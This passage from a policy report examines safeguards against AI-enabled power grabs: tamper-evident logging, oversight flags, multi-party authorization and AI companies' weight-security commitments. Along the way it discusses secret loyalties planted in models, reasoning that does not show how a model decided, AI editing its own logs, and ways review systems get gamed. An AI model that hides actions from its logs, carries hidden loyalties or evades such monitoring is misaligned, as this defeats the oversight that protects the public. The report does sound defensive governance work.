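A supporter could also use this explanation to excuse the failure of any proposal, however bad, but it can be tested. If it is right, organisations whose owners bear the losses from abuse should adopt these measures without being forced, and legislatures and auditors should favour them more than executives do. If a bank's shareholders or an opposition party that expects to govern soon don't want a measure either, hidden drawbacks are the more likely reason for its absence.

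Forethought hopes that leaders will accept limits on themselves because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. Under this uncertainty, which philosophers call a "veil of ignorance", even powerful people gain from a rule that binds everyone. The argument works better for a senator who may be in opposition in four years than for a president who already commands the armed forces. It also favours acting early, because as some AI companies and governments pull ahead of others, people learn more about whether the rule would protect or restrain them.

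### Whether small measures weaken support for large ones

A cheap measure can do harm if people take it as a solution. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested for this effect in six experiments, reported in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). They asked people about a carbon tax, and told some of them about a "nudge" that would enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. Support for the tax was lower among people who had the nudge as an option, including in an experiment with people involved in policymaking. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without paying much.

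When the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax, support for the tax recovered and support for the nudge did not fall.

These experiments measured what people said about climate policies, and nobody knows how large the effect would be for legislators considering AI safeguards. The running example shows how large it would have to be to make waiting the better choice. Suppose the threat probability is 5%, the chance of a timely warning is 90%, and the government plans to add the heavy package if it gets that warning. Waiting and then adopting the heavy package has an average loss of 14.9. Adopting the light package now, with its side benefit, and adding the heavy one later has an average loss of 11.9. But the light package may make legislators complacent, and if the chance that they go on to add the heavy one falls below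 about 82%, waiting has the lower average loss. A measure that does better in every state of the table can therefore still cause regret, because the table leaves out its effect on later decisions.

This problem disappears at a 50% chance of a timely warning, because the light package has an average loss of 29 even if the heavy one never follows, compared with 30.5 for waiting. So complacency matters most for gradual backsliding, where warnings are more likely, and less for a plot hidden inside a company. It also matters less when officials are likely to abuse the heavy package, since legislators may then be right not to adopt it.

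The remedy from the experiments is easy to apply. A government that introduces a light package should publish how much of the danger remains, which is 60% of the loss in the example, and how it would limit the cost of stronger measures.

### How people look for robust measures

Analysts usually lack numbers like those in the table, so they list several possible futures and look for policies that do well in all of them. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has done this most systematically for AI. For CFG's *AI Preparedness* (2026), researchers compiled more than forty policy options for Europe and judged them against five scenarios:

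- Plateau, in which progress slows and capable models spread widely.
- Big AI, in which a few companies dominate.
- Arms Race, in which the United States and China compete and safety comes second.
- Diplomacy, in which a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophe leads governments to cooperate.
- Takeoff, in which AI systems automate their own improvement.

Seven CFG staff members separately scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and noted the scenarios in which it would be especially valuable or harmful. They also voted for their ten favourites. An option was flagged as "controversial" if at least three evaluators saw a significant downside in some scenario or thought its value depended heavily on which scenario occurred.

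CFG rates six of the twenty surviving options as very urgent, including recruiting AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against hackers, and funding basic safety research. One of the less urgent options is technology for checking that countries keep international AI agreements, including logs that reveal tampering. CFG considers the technology essential in an arms race or a period of diplomacy but less pressing in a plateau, and gives it the highest difficulty score.

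CFG's idea of robustness is looser than the definition of a no-regret measure. Its staff asked whether an option would help in each future, but didn't estimate whether the help would exceed the cost. They listed a jointly run research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, although it would need a great deal of money and computing power. A no-regret measure also has to be worthwhile by itself, whereas CFG warns against picking options one at a time because it thinks partial adoption could leave Europe with fragments that can't compete.

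The five futures also differ mainly in how fast AI advances and which companies or countries lead. None of them centers on a president or an executive using AI to take over a state, so an option could do well in all five and still fail in the case that matters most here. The omission is not a fault in a study of Europe's strategic position, but an option is only "robust" relative to a particular list of futures, and readers need to check who drew up the list and why.

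### Agreement between people who disagree

Another method is to ask people with opposed forecasts what they would both support. In July 2025 a think tank at Georgetown University invited some of them to a two-day workshop to identify strong disagreements about the near future, and they were surprised to find few. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. Three members of the AI Futures Project, who think superintelligence could come within a decade, revised it with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades.

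They agreed on several measures that they think make sense in any future:

- AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decision-making.
- Developers of the most advanced models should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test the models during and after training, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection.
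- Governments should have enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- Nobody should be able to make very rapid advances in AI capabilities in secret.

The ban on autonomous control addresses power grabs most directly, because it would prevent a leader from replacing the officials who can refuse an order with AI. It is also the least likely of the four to come without drawbacks. Military commanders who expect a rival to use faster, fully automated systems will see it as a serious disadvantage, and the AI Futures Project members leave open handing over important decisions once AI systems have proved trustworthy.

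The agreement is impressive because the two sides differ so much about how likely dramatic change is. If both support a disclosure rule, its value probably doesn't depend on who is right about that. But they agree partly because they expected similar things in the next few years. Both thought, for instance, that until AI could do virtually everything people can, it would mostly be a tool unable to work alone for long. By late 2026, that description no longer fit coding agents. The shared measures still look sensible, but the two sides had not tested them against very different near-term futures.

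Agreement also comes more easily when proposals are general. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, starts from two broad requirements: people must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and rival powers must remain stable enough to make that possible. Hardly anyone would object to either, but neither is specific enough to guide a government's immediate decisions.

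### Better public knowledge

Rose Hadshar of Forethought prefers measures that work against several dangers at once. In an interview recorded in December 2025 with podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described three ways power could become concentrated. People might seize it, AI might take away workers' economic leverage, and AI might damage the public's ability to understand what is going on. The three reinforce each other, because people who have lost their leverage and can't follow events are easier to overpower.

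Tools that help people make sense of the world would counter all three. Hadshar leans towards them but stresses that nobody has mapped the problem well enough to be sure of the priorities. The most important users may be journalists and judges. Hadshar expects them to have to rely on AI to filter what they read, because events and information will move so fast. Biased filters could therefore weaken a court or a newspaper without anyone closing it.

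Such tools are useful even if no one is plotting, because good analysis has other uses. How much they would hinder a plotter is unknown. Whether they give anyone new power depends on their design, and Hadshar points out that a tool that helps citizens coordinate would also help conspirators do so.

Hadshar has the same worry about some measures that Forethought itself recommends, such as government oversight of AI companies. Even audits for secret loyalties could remove a check on the government. A well-meaning company might have hidden a way to shut its systems down if a president used them to seize power, and a thorough audit would find it. This is a poor reason to give up audits, since few people would want to depend on companies hiding things in military software. But it shows how hard it is to find a safeguard that shifts no power between groups.

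### Forethought's candidate rules

*AI-Enabled Coups* lists eight rules that "seem robustly positive". The table gives each rule's likely benefit in ordinary times and its main difficulty. The benefits and some of the difficulties are this report's own judgments, made by applying the payment test.

| Rule | Benefit if nobody is plotting | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems follow the law | Fewer unlawful decisions | Authorities may disagree about what the law requires |
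| No one person controls enough military AI for a coup | Fewer rash or mistaken orders | Slower command |
| AI refuses to help defeat security or plant secret loyalties, and developers log and review internal use | Less theft and sabotage | Legitimate safety research can look the same |
| Military AI comes from several independent developers | Competition, and a backup if one system fails | Duplicated cost |
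| Powerful hacking AI secures critical systems before wide release | Fewer successful attacks by anyone | Finding a flaw to fix it is also the first step in exploiting it |
| Government bodies oversee AI weapons development | Fewer accidents | More power for the overseers |
| Many people have access to AI for strategy and general office work | Wider economic benefits | Some users will misuse it |
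| Government AI serves no party's interests | Fairer administration | Hard to say where policy ends and partisanship begins |

Forethought has significant uncertainty about which rules on its list would work best, and it thinks that rules strong enough to prevent coups may be hard to write without greatly reducing productivity. A rule that reduces productivity is also easier for a power-seeking leader to remove, because the leader can point to the loss. "Robustly positive" therefore means that a rule probably helps on balance, which is a weaker claim than "no-regret". Securing critical systems comes closest to no-regret, since hackers attack them every day. Distributing control of military AI may be the most valuable rule against a coup, but generals are unlikely to accept that it has no drawbacks.

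### How much agreement proves

Disclosure and record-keeping appear in most of these lists. *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, a law review article by Herbosch, compares the EU's AI Act with a proposed American ban on state AI laws and also supports documentation duties. Herbosch argues that these duties bring large benefits for a small compliance burden and help regulators prepare for more advanced AI. The article calls this a "Pareto principle" for AI regulation, by analogy with the rule of thumb that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects.

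The overlap reflects fewer independent judgments than it seems to. Herbosch is affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, where Winter and Bullock developed their case for preparing to regulate. Hadshar helped write Forethought's list. CFG's staff took many of their options from CFG's earlier work. People who read the same papers and attend the same workshops tend to agree, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among strangers.

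Almost none of them would bear the burden of the measures, either. A broader test would ask procurement officers, military commanders and AI companies' security staff which safeguards they could accept. The Asterisk article remains the best evidence of the group, because its contributors had publicly taken opposite positions and had little reason to make concessions. It supports the view that people can adopt disclosure rules without first settling how likely superintelligence is. It doesn't show how burdensome those rules would be or whether they would stop anyone from seizing power.

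Energy efficiency also had broad expert support before researchers measured its effects in Michigan homes. Nobody can run that kind of experiment on coups, but researchers can measure the ordinary effects of record-keeping, second approvals and published contracts in the many organisations that already use them.

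## Logging how governments and AI companies use AI

Replacing staff with AI leaves fewer people who could report an abuse of power. If an official tells ten subordinates to dig through the tax records of opposition politicians, any of them can talk. If the official gives the job to an AI system instead, the only trace may be whatever record the system leaves. Logging is meant to ensure that a record exists, that nobody can secretly change it, and that someone independent reads it.

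### What to record

To reconstruct the tax-records job, reviewers would need the instructions, the files and databases the system drew on, its output, and any action it took, such as sending a message. An access log that recorded only a name, a time and the program used would not be enough. Reviewers would also need to know which version of the model ran, because the same request can produce a different result after an update. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for this purpose. It would document each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and would join the record that courts examine when someone challenges an agency's decision. US agencies would need many dossiers, since they reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

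Logs should also show how information was selected for a decision-maker. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, describes how eunuchs at the Tang dynasty court began as messengers for urgent military orders and came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Whoever configures the AI system that finds and summarises documents for a minister has similar influence. Niu wants organisations to record what evidence a system showed, what it left out, which options it offered and what happened when a user objected. Recording omissions is difficult because a search of a million files leaves out nearly all of them. A practical substitute would be to keep the search terms, the ranking rules and the files ranked just below those shown.

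An AI company would need to record who instructed its internal models, what data and code went into each new model, and what orders it gave the AI systems doing its research. Planting a secret loyalty in a model requires somebody to give such an order at least once.

AI is in one way easier to check than people, because AI systems "think out loud", as Forethought points out, and other AI systems can examine this written reasoning for suspicious behaviour. But a model's written reasoning does not always accurately show how it reached an answer, so reviewers should give more weight to the instructions it received and the actions it took.

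### Making a log hard to alter

Whoever runs an ordinary log can edit it. Engineers can make edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody has a practical way to find a second piece of data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

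h(n) = H(record n, h(n − 1))

If somebody alters record 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Somebody who controls the whole log could still recalculate them all to make the forgery consistent. The agency therefore has to send the latest fingerprint, say every hour, to bodies it doesn't control, such as a court and the legislature's auditors. A forged chain won't match the fingerprints they hold.

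The fingerprints prove that someone tampered with the log, but restoring the original records requires a full copy held by a separate body. The agency can't erase that copy, and if it is encrypted and a court keeps the key, the custodian can't browse it. Arranging the fingerprints in a branching structure called a Merkle tree lets an auditor confirm that one record belongs to a log of a million by checking about 20 fingerprints, without seeing the other records.

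The AI system must also be unable to edit its own log, since it could otherwise hide what it did.

Actions that never enter the log are a harder problem. Designers can reduce it by having the system refuse to act until the log confirms it has received the instruction, and by numbering entries so that gaps show. Neither step helps if an office uses a tool that isn't connected to the log.

### From a record to a response

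The Pentagon reports half a million daily users on its AI platform, and no team of people could read all of that output. Suppose each user has five sessions a day and a reviewing model wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000. That makes 250 false alarms a day, and if each takes an hour to check, they would occupy about 31 full-time staff. That is affordable, but a plotter can easily make each session look harmless. One request might be for a judge's travel schedule, another for a draft emergency order, and a third for a list of commanders due to retire.

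Reviewing many sessions together works better than reviewing each one alone. Suppose each office in a department looks up a sitting legislator for routine work about twice a month, at random times. An office would make 12 or more such lookups in a month by chance only about once in 730,000 months. In a department of 1,000 offices, flagging every lookup would produce 24,000 flags a year, whereas flagging only offices that reach 12 in a month would produce a false alarm about once in 60 years. Real work comes in bursts, for example before a hearing, so the actual false alarm rate would be higher. A careful plotter could also spread the lookups across offices, which is a reason to count them by the person searched for as well as by office.

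Forethought would send such flags automatically to an oversight body, ideally one like the court that supervises intelligence surveillance or a committee of Congress. It would also let whistleblowers in national security agencies talk to Congress, and give the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, more capacity to examine AI in those agencies. Where the flags go matters more than the software, because a flag sent only to the official who gave the order achieves nothing.

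When a use of AI is flagged, reviewers should first preserve the related records, then ask the user for an explanation, and suspend the user's access if the explanation is inadequate. One American rule goes further by requiring notice to someone with a reason to object. If the FBI searches certain surveillance data for a member of Congress by name, it generally has to notify that member and congressional leaders promptly. A similar rule would make it much harder for a president to use AI to investigate opposition legislators in secret.

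### What contracts and laws require

Forethought proposes that Congress require comprehensive logging of government AI use and designate the logs as federal records. Current contracts often hinder this by requiring AI companies to retain no customer data. That requirement helps protect government secrets, but it also means that the company can't detect misuse afterwards and that any record of the work is held by the agency that did it.

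Fingerprints could partly solve this problem. A vendor could delete the content of each session and keep only its fingerprint, calculated with random data added so that nobody can guess short messages by trial and error. If an agency later produced an altered log, it would not match the vendor's fingerprints. The vendor would learn nothing about what the government had asked.

The Federal Records Act already bars agencies from destroying records without a schedule approved by the National Archives, and it defines records to include information in any form that documents an agency's decisions and activities. But the Archives' general schedules let agencies discard "transitory" and "intermediary" material once they no longer need it, and an agency could easily put AI prompts and drafts into one of those categories. A statute that designated the logs as records and set a minimum retention period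 would close that gap. People could request the logs under the Freedom of Information Act, although the exemption for classified material would cover most military and intelligence use. A separate law covers the president's staff and leaves the president in charge of preserving their records while in office.

The EU's AI Act is more specific. It requires developers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, and both developers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk list includes many uses by police, border agencies and courts. Logs for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

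The Act originally set these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems such as those the police use, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the uses most relevant to a coup.

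### The FBI's searches for Americans' data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act provides the longest public record of how logging affects a powerful government tool. The law lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The resulting database also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search it for an American's name. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for requiring a warrant, reports that they have used it to look for protesters across the political spectrum, members of Congress, journalists and campaign donors, the kinds of search a would-be autocrat would also want to run.

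The FBI's yearly counts come from The Record for 2021 and from the government's summary, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, for the later years.

| Year | Searches for Americans' data | Main change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Staff had to explain searches in their own words from the autumn |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Staff now had to opt in to searching this database |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating penalties for careless searches |
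| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, prior approval and an audit of every search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Same rules |

The biggest drop, of 96%, followed a change to a default setting, so record-keeping probably does not explain the whole fall. Before the change, a general search of FBI systems included the Section 702 data unless the user excluded it.

Written justifications alone did much less. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's searches broke the law and the Constitution, partly because the bureau kept inadequate records of them. The FBI changed its systems in 2019 so that staff had to document a reason, but reviewers still found significant violations in 2020 and 2021, according to DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). At first, staff could pick a reason from a preset list. After the court questioned whether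 that was effective, the FBI made them type out the specific facts.

Records let outsiders see the problem. Justice Department lawyers who reviewed samples of searches identified the rise in improper ones from about 2016, and the inspector general credits oversight with exposing the FBI's failures and prompting the reforms. In 2025 the inspector general reported that widespread improper searching appeared to have stopped and that most remaining violations were administrative errors such as typos. PCLOB, the federal privacy board, likewise concluded in 2026 that the FBI's auditing had become more thorough.

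However, that good result covers only searches the FBI recorded. In August 2024 the Justice Department's National Security Division learned of a tool called the "advanced filter function". It let agents pick a foreign target, choose from a list of people in contact with that target, and read those people's communications. The FBI didn't treat this as searching, so it neither counted nor audited the tool's use, and Just Security reports that agents probably skipped the approvals and written reasons too. The division took several months to decide whether these were searches, and the FBI disabled the tool only in early 2025. The division told the court that it had no historical data for checking them. The totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore minimums, and nobody knows how many searches they omit.

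Even the recorded numbers are hard to interpret. Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reported the increase from an FBI letter to two senators, while the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) described the rise as slight. The Record adds that the share of searches that returned any data fell from 38% to 28%. About 2,100 searches therefore returned data in each year, and nearly all of the increase was in searches that found nothing. Agents may have been ruling people out or searching on weaker grounds, and the counts don't show which.

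The audits had drawbacks. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they feared staff were avoiding searches they ought to run, and some blamed "audit fatigue". Missed searches could matter because, by the government's count, Section 702 data feeds into over 60% of the president's daily briefing (Michigan Public, 2026). The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies throughout, and its head resigned in April 2025, a month after staff learned the office would lose its independent standing inside the bureau. For a time, two teams reviewed every search, which the inspector general thought wasteful.

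A safeguard with an expiry date can evidently end before the power it restrains. Congress set the audit duty to expire by April 20, 2026, and let Section 702 itself lapse at the end of June 12, according to Michigan Public. As of July 18, Congress had not renewed the law, according to ModernAction's *Congress has not renewed a major surveillance law after Section 702 lapsed* (2026). The surveillance continues because the court has certified it until March 2027, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

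### The 2023 theft of officials' email

In the spring of 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read mailboxes at 22 organisations. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador in Beijing, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft in mid-June. It could do so because it paid for a premium level of logging that recorded when someone opened individual messages, and its analysts had written a rule to flag unusual access. Customers on standard licences had no such records and could not have found the intrusion that way. The next month Microsoft agreed to give more customers the detailed logs at no extra charge, and it doubled the standard retention period to 180 days. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers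 got the key, partly because it had already deleted the relevant logs.

Logging is therefore useful in ordinary times, but in this case the benefit came from detailed records together with a rule for spotting anomalies and staff who followed up the alert. The case is weaker evidence about power grabs, because these hackers were outsiders who could not edit the State Department's logs or tell its analysts to ignore an alert. A cabinet secretary or a company's chief executive might be able to do both.

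### What logging costs

Storing text is almost free. If each of the Pentagon's half a million daily AI users has 50 exchanges a day of 10 kilobytes each, they produce about 62 terabytes in a working year. Keeping that for a year costs about $15,000 at a typical commercial price of around $20 per terabyte per month. Having a model read all of it costs roughly $16 million, at $1 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Classified systems are more expensive and agents produce much more text than people, but even $100 million a year would be small in the running example, where one unit of cost is about $27 billion.

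Ten years of logging at $100 million a year would cost about 0.04 units. If logging averted only 1% of the loss from a power grab, it would be worth that price at a threat probability of about 0.4%, before counting any benefit from catching hackers or improper searches.

The larger burdens, such as the effect on people's work, are harder to put in a budget. Caputo uses the term "scrutability tax" for the delay and defensive documentation that agencies take on as procedures accumulate. In one case, regulators took three years to change one number in an air quality standard and wrote a 200-page introduction to it. Automatic logging avoids much of this because staff don't have to write anything extra. Requiring a written reason for every use of AI would create that extra work, so it makes sense to require one only for sensitive uses, such as searches for named citizens.

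A central archive of everything a government has asked its AI systems would also be among the most valuable things a foreign intelligence service could steal. Splitting and encrypting the archive helps, as does deleting routine records on a fixed schedule, although Microsoft's missing logs show the risk of deleting them too soon.

The most serious danger is that a leader could use the logs against people who might resist. An official who asks an AI system whether an order is legal, or how to contact an inspector general, leaves a record of doubt. A president planning to seize power could search those records to decide whom to dismiss first. Logging therefore fails the test of giving nobody new power if the agency's leaders can search the logs freely. It comes much closer to passing if they need an outside body's consent to read an individual's records, and if questions to lawyers and inspectors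 general get special protection.

### When review teaches people how to pass it

Good records can help a bad government in a second way. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models a government that builds a review process for AI-assisted decisions in good faith and later hands it to a successor who wants to weaken democratic checks. The review passes or flags each proposed action, so the successor's staff can keep revising an action until it passes. To turn a regulatory agency against political opponents, a leader once had to persuade many officials to bend the rules the same way. With a standard AI review, the staff need only find wording that passes and reuse it.

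Let F be the probability that democratic checks fail once such a successor is in office. Open illegality succeeds with probability F0. Abuse that stays within the forms of law succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−μ), where μ measures how many usable openings the successor can expect to find. Democracy survives only if both fail, which, if they are independent, has a probability of (1 − F0)exp(−μ). So

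F = 1 − (1 − F0)exp(−μ)

If each attempt has a chance q of producing a harmful action that passes review and lasts, and the staff make M attempts at each of N decision points, the probability that every attempt fails is (1 − q)^(MN). For small q, this is close to exp(−MNq), which is where the exponential comes from. If q is 1 in 1,000 and the staff make ten attempts at each of 50 decision points, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 39%.

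Peterson's main results use a simpler form:

μ = μ0 + ηxs

μ0 is the vulnerability without any standardized AI review, x is the share of official decisions that go through such review, and s is the degree of standardization, from 0 to 1. η converts x and s into risk, and stronger safeguards make η smaller.

More standardization has two opposite effects. It lowers F0, because departures from a uniform procedure are easy to spot, but with diminishing returns, since the first rules deter the most blatant abuses. It also raises μ, because a stable boundary between pass and flag is easier to learn. Further standardization increases the total risk when

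(1 − F0)ηx > −dF0/ds

The left side is the extra risk from abuse that passes review, and the right side is the remaining gain in deterring open abuse.

Some invented numbers show the turning point. Let F0 be 0.5 × exp(−3s), μ0 be 0.05, and ηx be 0.3.

| Design | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | Total risk F |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standardization (s = 0) | 50% | 5% | 52% |
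| Turning point (s = 0.57) | 9% | 20% | 27% |
| Full standardization (s = 1) | 2% | 30% | 31% |
| Full auditability, little standardization | 2% | 10% | 13% |

The last row uses Peterson's distinction between two things that reforms usually deliver together. Auditability is how easily overseers can see and challenge what happened. Standardization, in the narrow sense, is how predictable the approval criteria are for insiders. In the model, more auditability always lowers the risk, and more predictability for insiders always raises it. With auditability at 1 and insider-facing standardization at 0.2, the total risk is less than half that of full standardization.

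The risk also grows with the share of decisions that go through the system. With full standardization and the same numbers, the chance of successful abuse within the rules passes 20% once that share reaches about 58%. Peterson expects governments to drift past such points. Human reviewers can handle only so many doubtful cases, so an agency that expands its use of AI has to make its criteria more uniform, and pressure to cut costs increases both AI use and uniformity. When the pressure eases, later governments undo only part of the change because rebuilding an established system is expensive.

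This theory has no data behind it yet. Peterson acknowledges that clearer rules might shrink the grey area in which contested actions pass, and an appendix shows that the turning point disappears if the grey area shrinks fast enough. The FBI's ready-made list of reasons is the closest real example of a review that required the same few answers every time. But the inspector general traced many of the improper searches to staff who misunderstood the rule, and clearer criteria and better training helped them.

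Agencies can help confused staff without helping schemers by publishing the legal rule and training people in it, while keeping the reviewing software's thresholds and patterns from the people under review. Flags should go to an independent body before they go to the user, because instant results would let a schemer revise an order until it passes. The log should keep abandoned drafts as well as final versions, because forty revisions of the same order, each closer to what the software accepts, are worth flagging.

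Peterson recommends limiting how many versions an official can submit, separating the people who evaluate an action from those who carry it out, and providing remedies quick enough to reverse a harmful action before it takes lasting effect. Logging directly supports the first two. The third depends on courts and legislatures, and the FBI's filter tool stayed in use for months after government lawyers had found it.

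## Requiring several people to authorize powerful uses of AI

Multi-party authorization lets any approver block an abuse before it happens. Logs help people discover an abuse afterward, which is too late if it was a successful seizure of power. Where AI has replaced the officials and soldiers who might have refused an order, requiring several approvers would put a few people back at the points where an abuse would do the most damage.

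### Where the rule would apply

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run the model without the developer's filters and logs, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Developers may also keep versions without safeguards for their own research. Forethought suggests allowing access to those versions only through interfaces that log every use, allowing it only with several people's permission, or not training them at all. This is difficult because researchers constantly retrain models, and any retraining run could produce a model that ignores its rules.

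Changes to training matter because anyone who wants to plant a secret loyalty in a model has to alter the data, the code or the finished weights. Forethought proposes that several people review all the code used to develop a model, and that different human teams control different stages of the work, even once AI could do all of it. A fingerprint of the finished weights, stored in several places, would reveal any later tampering.

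The third use is giving orders to large numbers of military AI systems. These orders could pass through several officers or require approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them. Forethought also suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command, and geofencing weapons to restrict where they can operate. The limit on force would have to be low. Tom Davidson argued on AXRP that a plotter might need only a tenth of an automated force if the other nine-tenths were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

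### What the arithmetic depends on

Suppose each approver would go along with an unlawful order with probability 0.2. Three approvers who decide independently all agree with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if one leader picked all three, they may think alike or fear the same person. Let c be the share of cases in which they act as one, q the probability that an approver goes along, and n the number of approvers. An unlawful order then passes with probability

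cq + (1 − c)qⁿ

If c is one half, three approvers let through 0.1 + 0.004, or about 10%, of unlawful orders. Adding approvers hardly helps, because the total can't fall below cq, which is 10% here. Making the approvers more independent helps a great deal, and if c falls to 0.1, three of them let through only 2.7%. Three copies of the same AI model would be among the worst approvers, since they would tend to make the same mistake.

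Approvers also sometimes wrongly block lawful orders. If three approvers must all agree, and each independently refuses 2% of lawful orders by mistake, together they delay about 6% of them (1 − 0.98³). A government can reduce these delays by letting an order proceed over a single objection.

| Approvals needed | Unlawful order passes, independent approvers | Unlawful order passes, approvers act as one half the time | Lawful order blocked, independent approvers |
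|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Three of three | 0.8% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 10.3% | 0.4% |

With independent approvers, four of five is better than three of three on both counts, though it takes up more people's time.

All of this assumes that the leader cannot replace someone who refuses. A leader who can do so needs to ask only 15 people, on average, to fill three seats with people who will agree. In October 1973, Richard Nixon had to ask three people before one agreed to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and the deputy attorney general each refused and resigned, and the third in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order.

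The refusals still mattered because they were public and caused an outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency. Approvers can expose an unlawful order as well as block it. If 80% of approvers refuse an unlawful order and 30% of those who refuse report it to an outside body, three independent approvers would produce at least one report 56% of the time, compared with 24% for a single approver.

### The nuclear two-person rule and the NSA's version

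The best-known precedent is the rule that at least two authorized people must be present whenever anybody has access to an American nuclear weapon. Each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also requires a matching command from a second crew elsewhere.

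These precautions stop a rogue officer, but they do not restrain the president, who needs nobody's consent to order a strike. The crews check whether an order is authentic but do not judge whether it is wise. When Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty in 1973, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, the Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. A two-person rule for AI weapons could likewise stop operators from acting alone without restraining the leader who commands them.

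Other agencies adopted two-person rules after insiders betrayed them. The Navy did so for encryption keys after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold some to the Soviet Union, according to the Schneier on Security blog post *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. The post calls the measure effective but expensive. The National Security Agency followed in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor, took about 1.5 million documents. Big Think's *Pity The Honest System Administrator* reported that the agency wanted to prevent any of its 1,000 system administrators from having unfettered access. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the two people should have comparable authority and experience, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*. This condition is sensible because a trainee is unlikely to challenge a superior.

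The agency had about 15,000 sites to fix, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of its 40 new security measures. The Department of Defense Inspector General then audited seven of the riskiest measures and reported in August 2016 that the agency had fully carried out two. The agency had only partly introduced two-person access to data centres. Auditors found unlocked server racks or other exposed equipment at three of the four sites they visited, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys.

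The agency also didn't know how many people had privileged access before the leak, because it had tracked them in a manual spreadsheet that it no longer had. It made some of them reapply to get a new count, reported the result as a reduction, and then let the number rise. The agency replied that it had acted in a hurry after an unforeseen leak and that its progress was "a good news story". The four sites weren't randomly sampled, so they can't show how common the lapses were. But the agency was wealthy, had a strong motive and was closely watched by Congress, and its rule still had visible gaps three years later.

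Snowden's documents also exposed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which a federal appeals court ruled unlawful in 2015. A working two-person rule would probably have prevented that disclosure along with his others. An office that requires a colleague's approval to open sensitive files therefore needs a separate, protected way for one person to take evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector general or a legislator.

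### What AI companies have promised

AI companies already use versions of the rule to protect their model weights. In June 2024, OpenAI said it required several people to approve access to the storage that holds its research models. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for multi-party authorization, mandatory code review, and temporary access that an employee would have to justify and a colleague would have to approve. By May 2025, Anthropic required two-party authorization for access to weights, one of more than 100 security controls it applied when it released Claude Opus 4.

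Those controls were aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers without government backing. In the same month, the company amended its policy so that that security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, the people best placed to plant a secret loyalty.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives more weight to the insider problem. The policy recommends that, once AI can do the work of top research teams, companies have controls strong enough to stop any employee, including the chief executive, from getting around the company's rules on use. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it unilaterally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company had previously presented some of the policy's industry-wide recommendations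 as its own commitments.

Anthropic's reason is that a careful company could fall behind careless ones. That is a fair argument against one company pausing research alone, but a weaker one against requiring a second signature from the chief executive, which would take very little time. The measures Anthropic plans to take by itself are closer to logging. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders.

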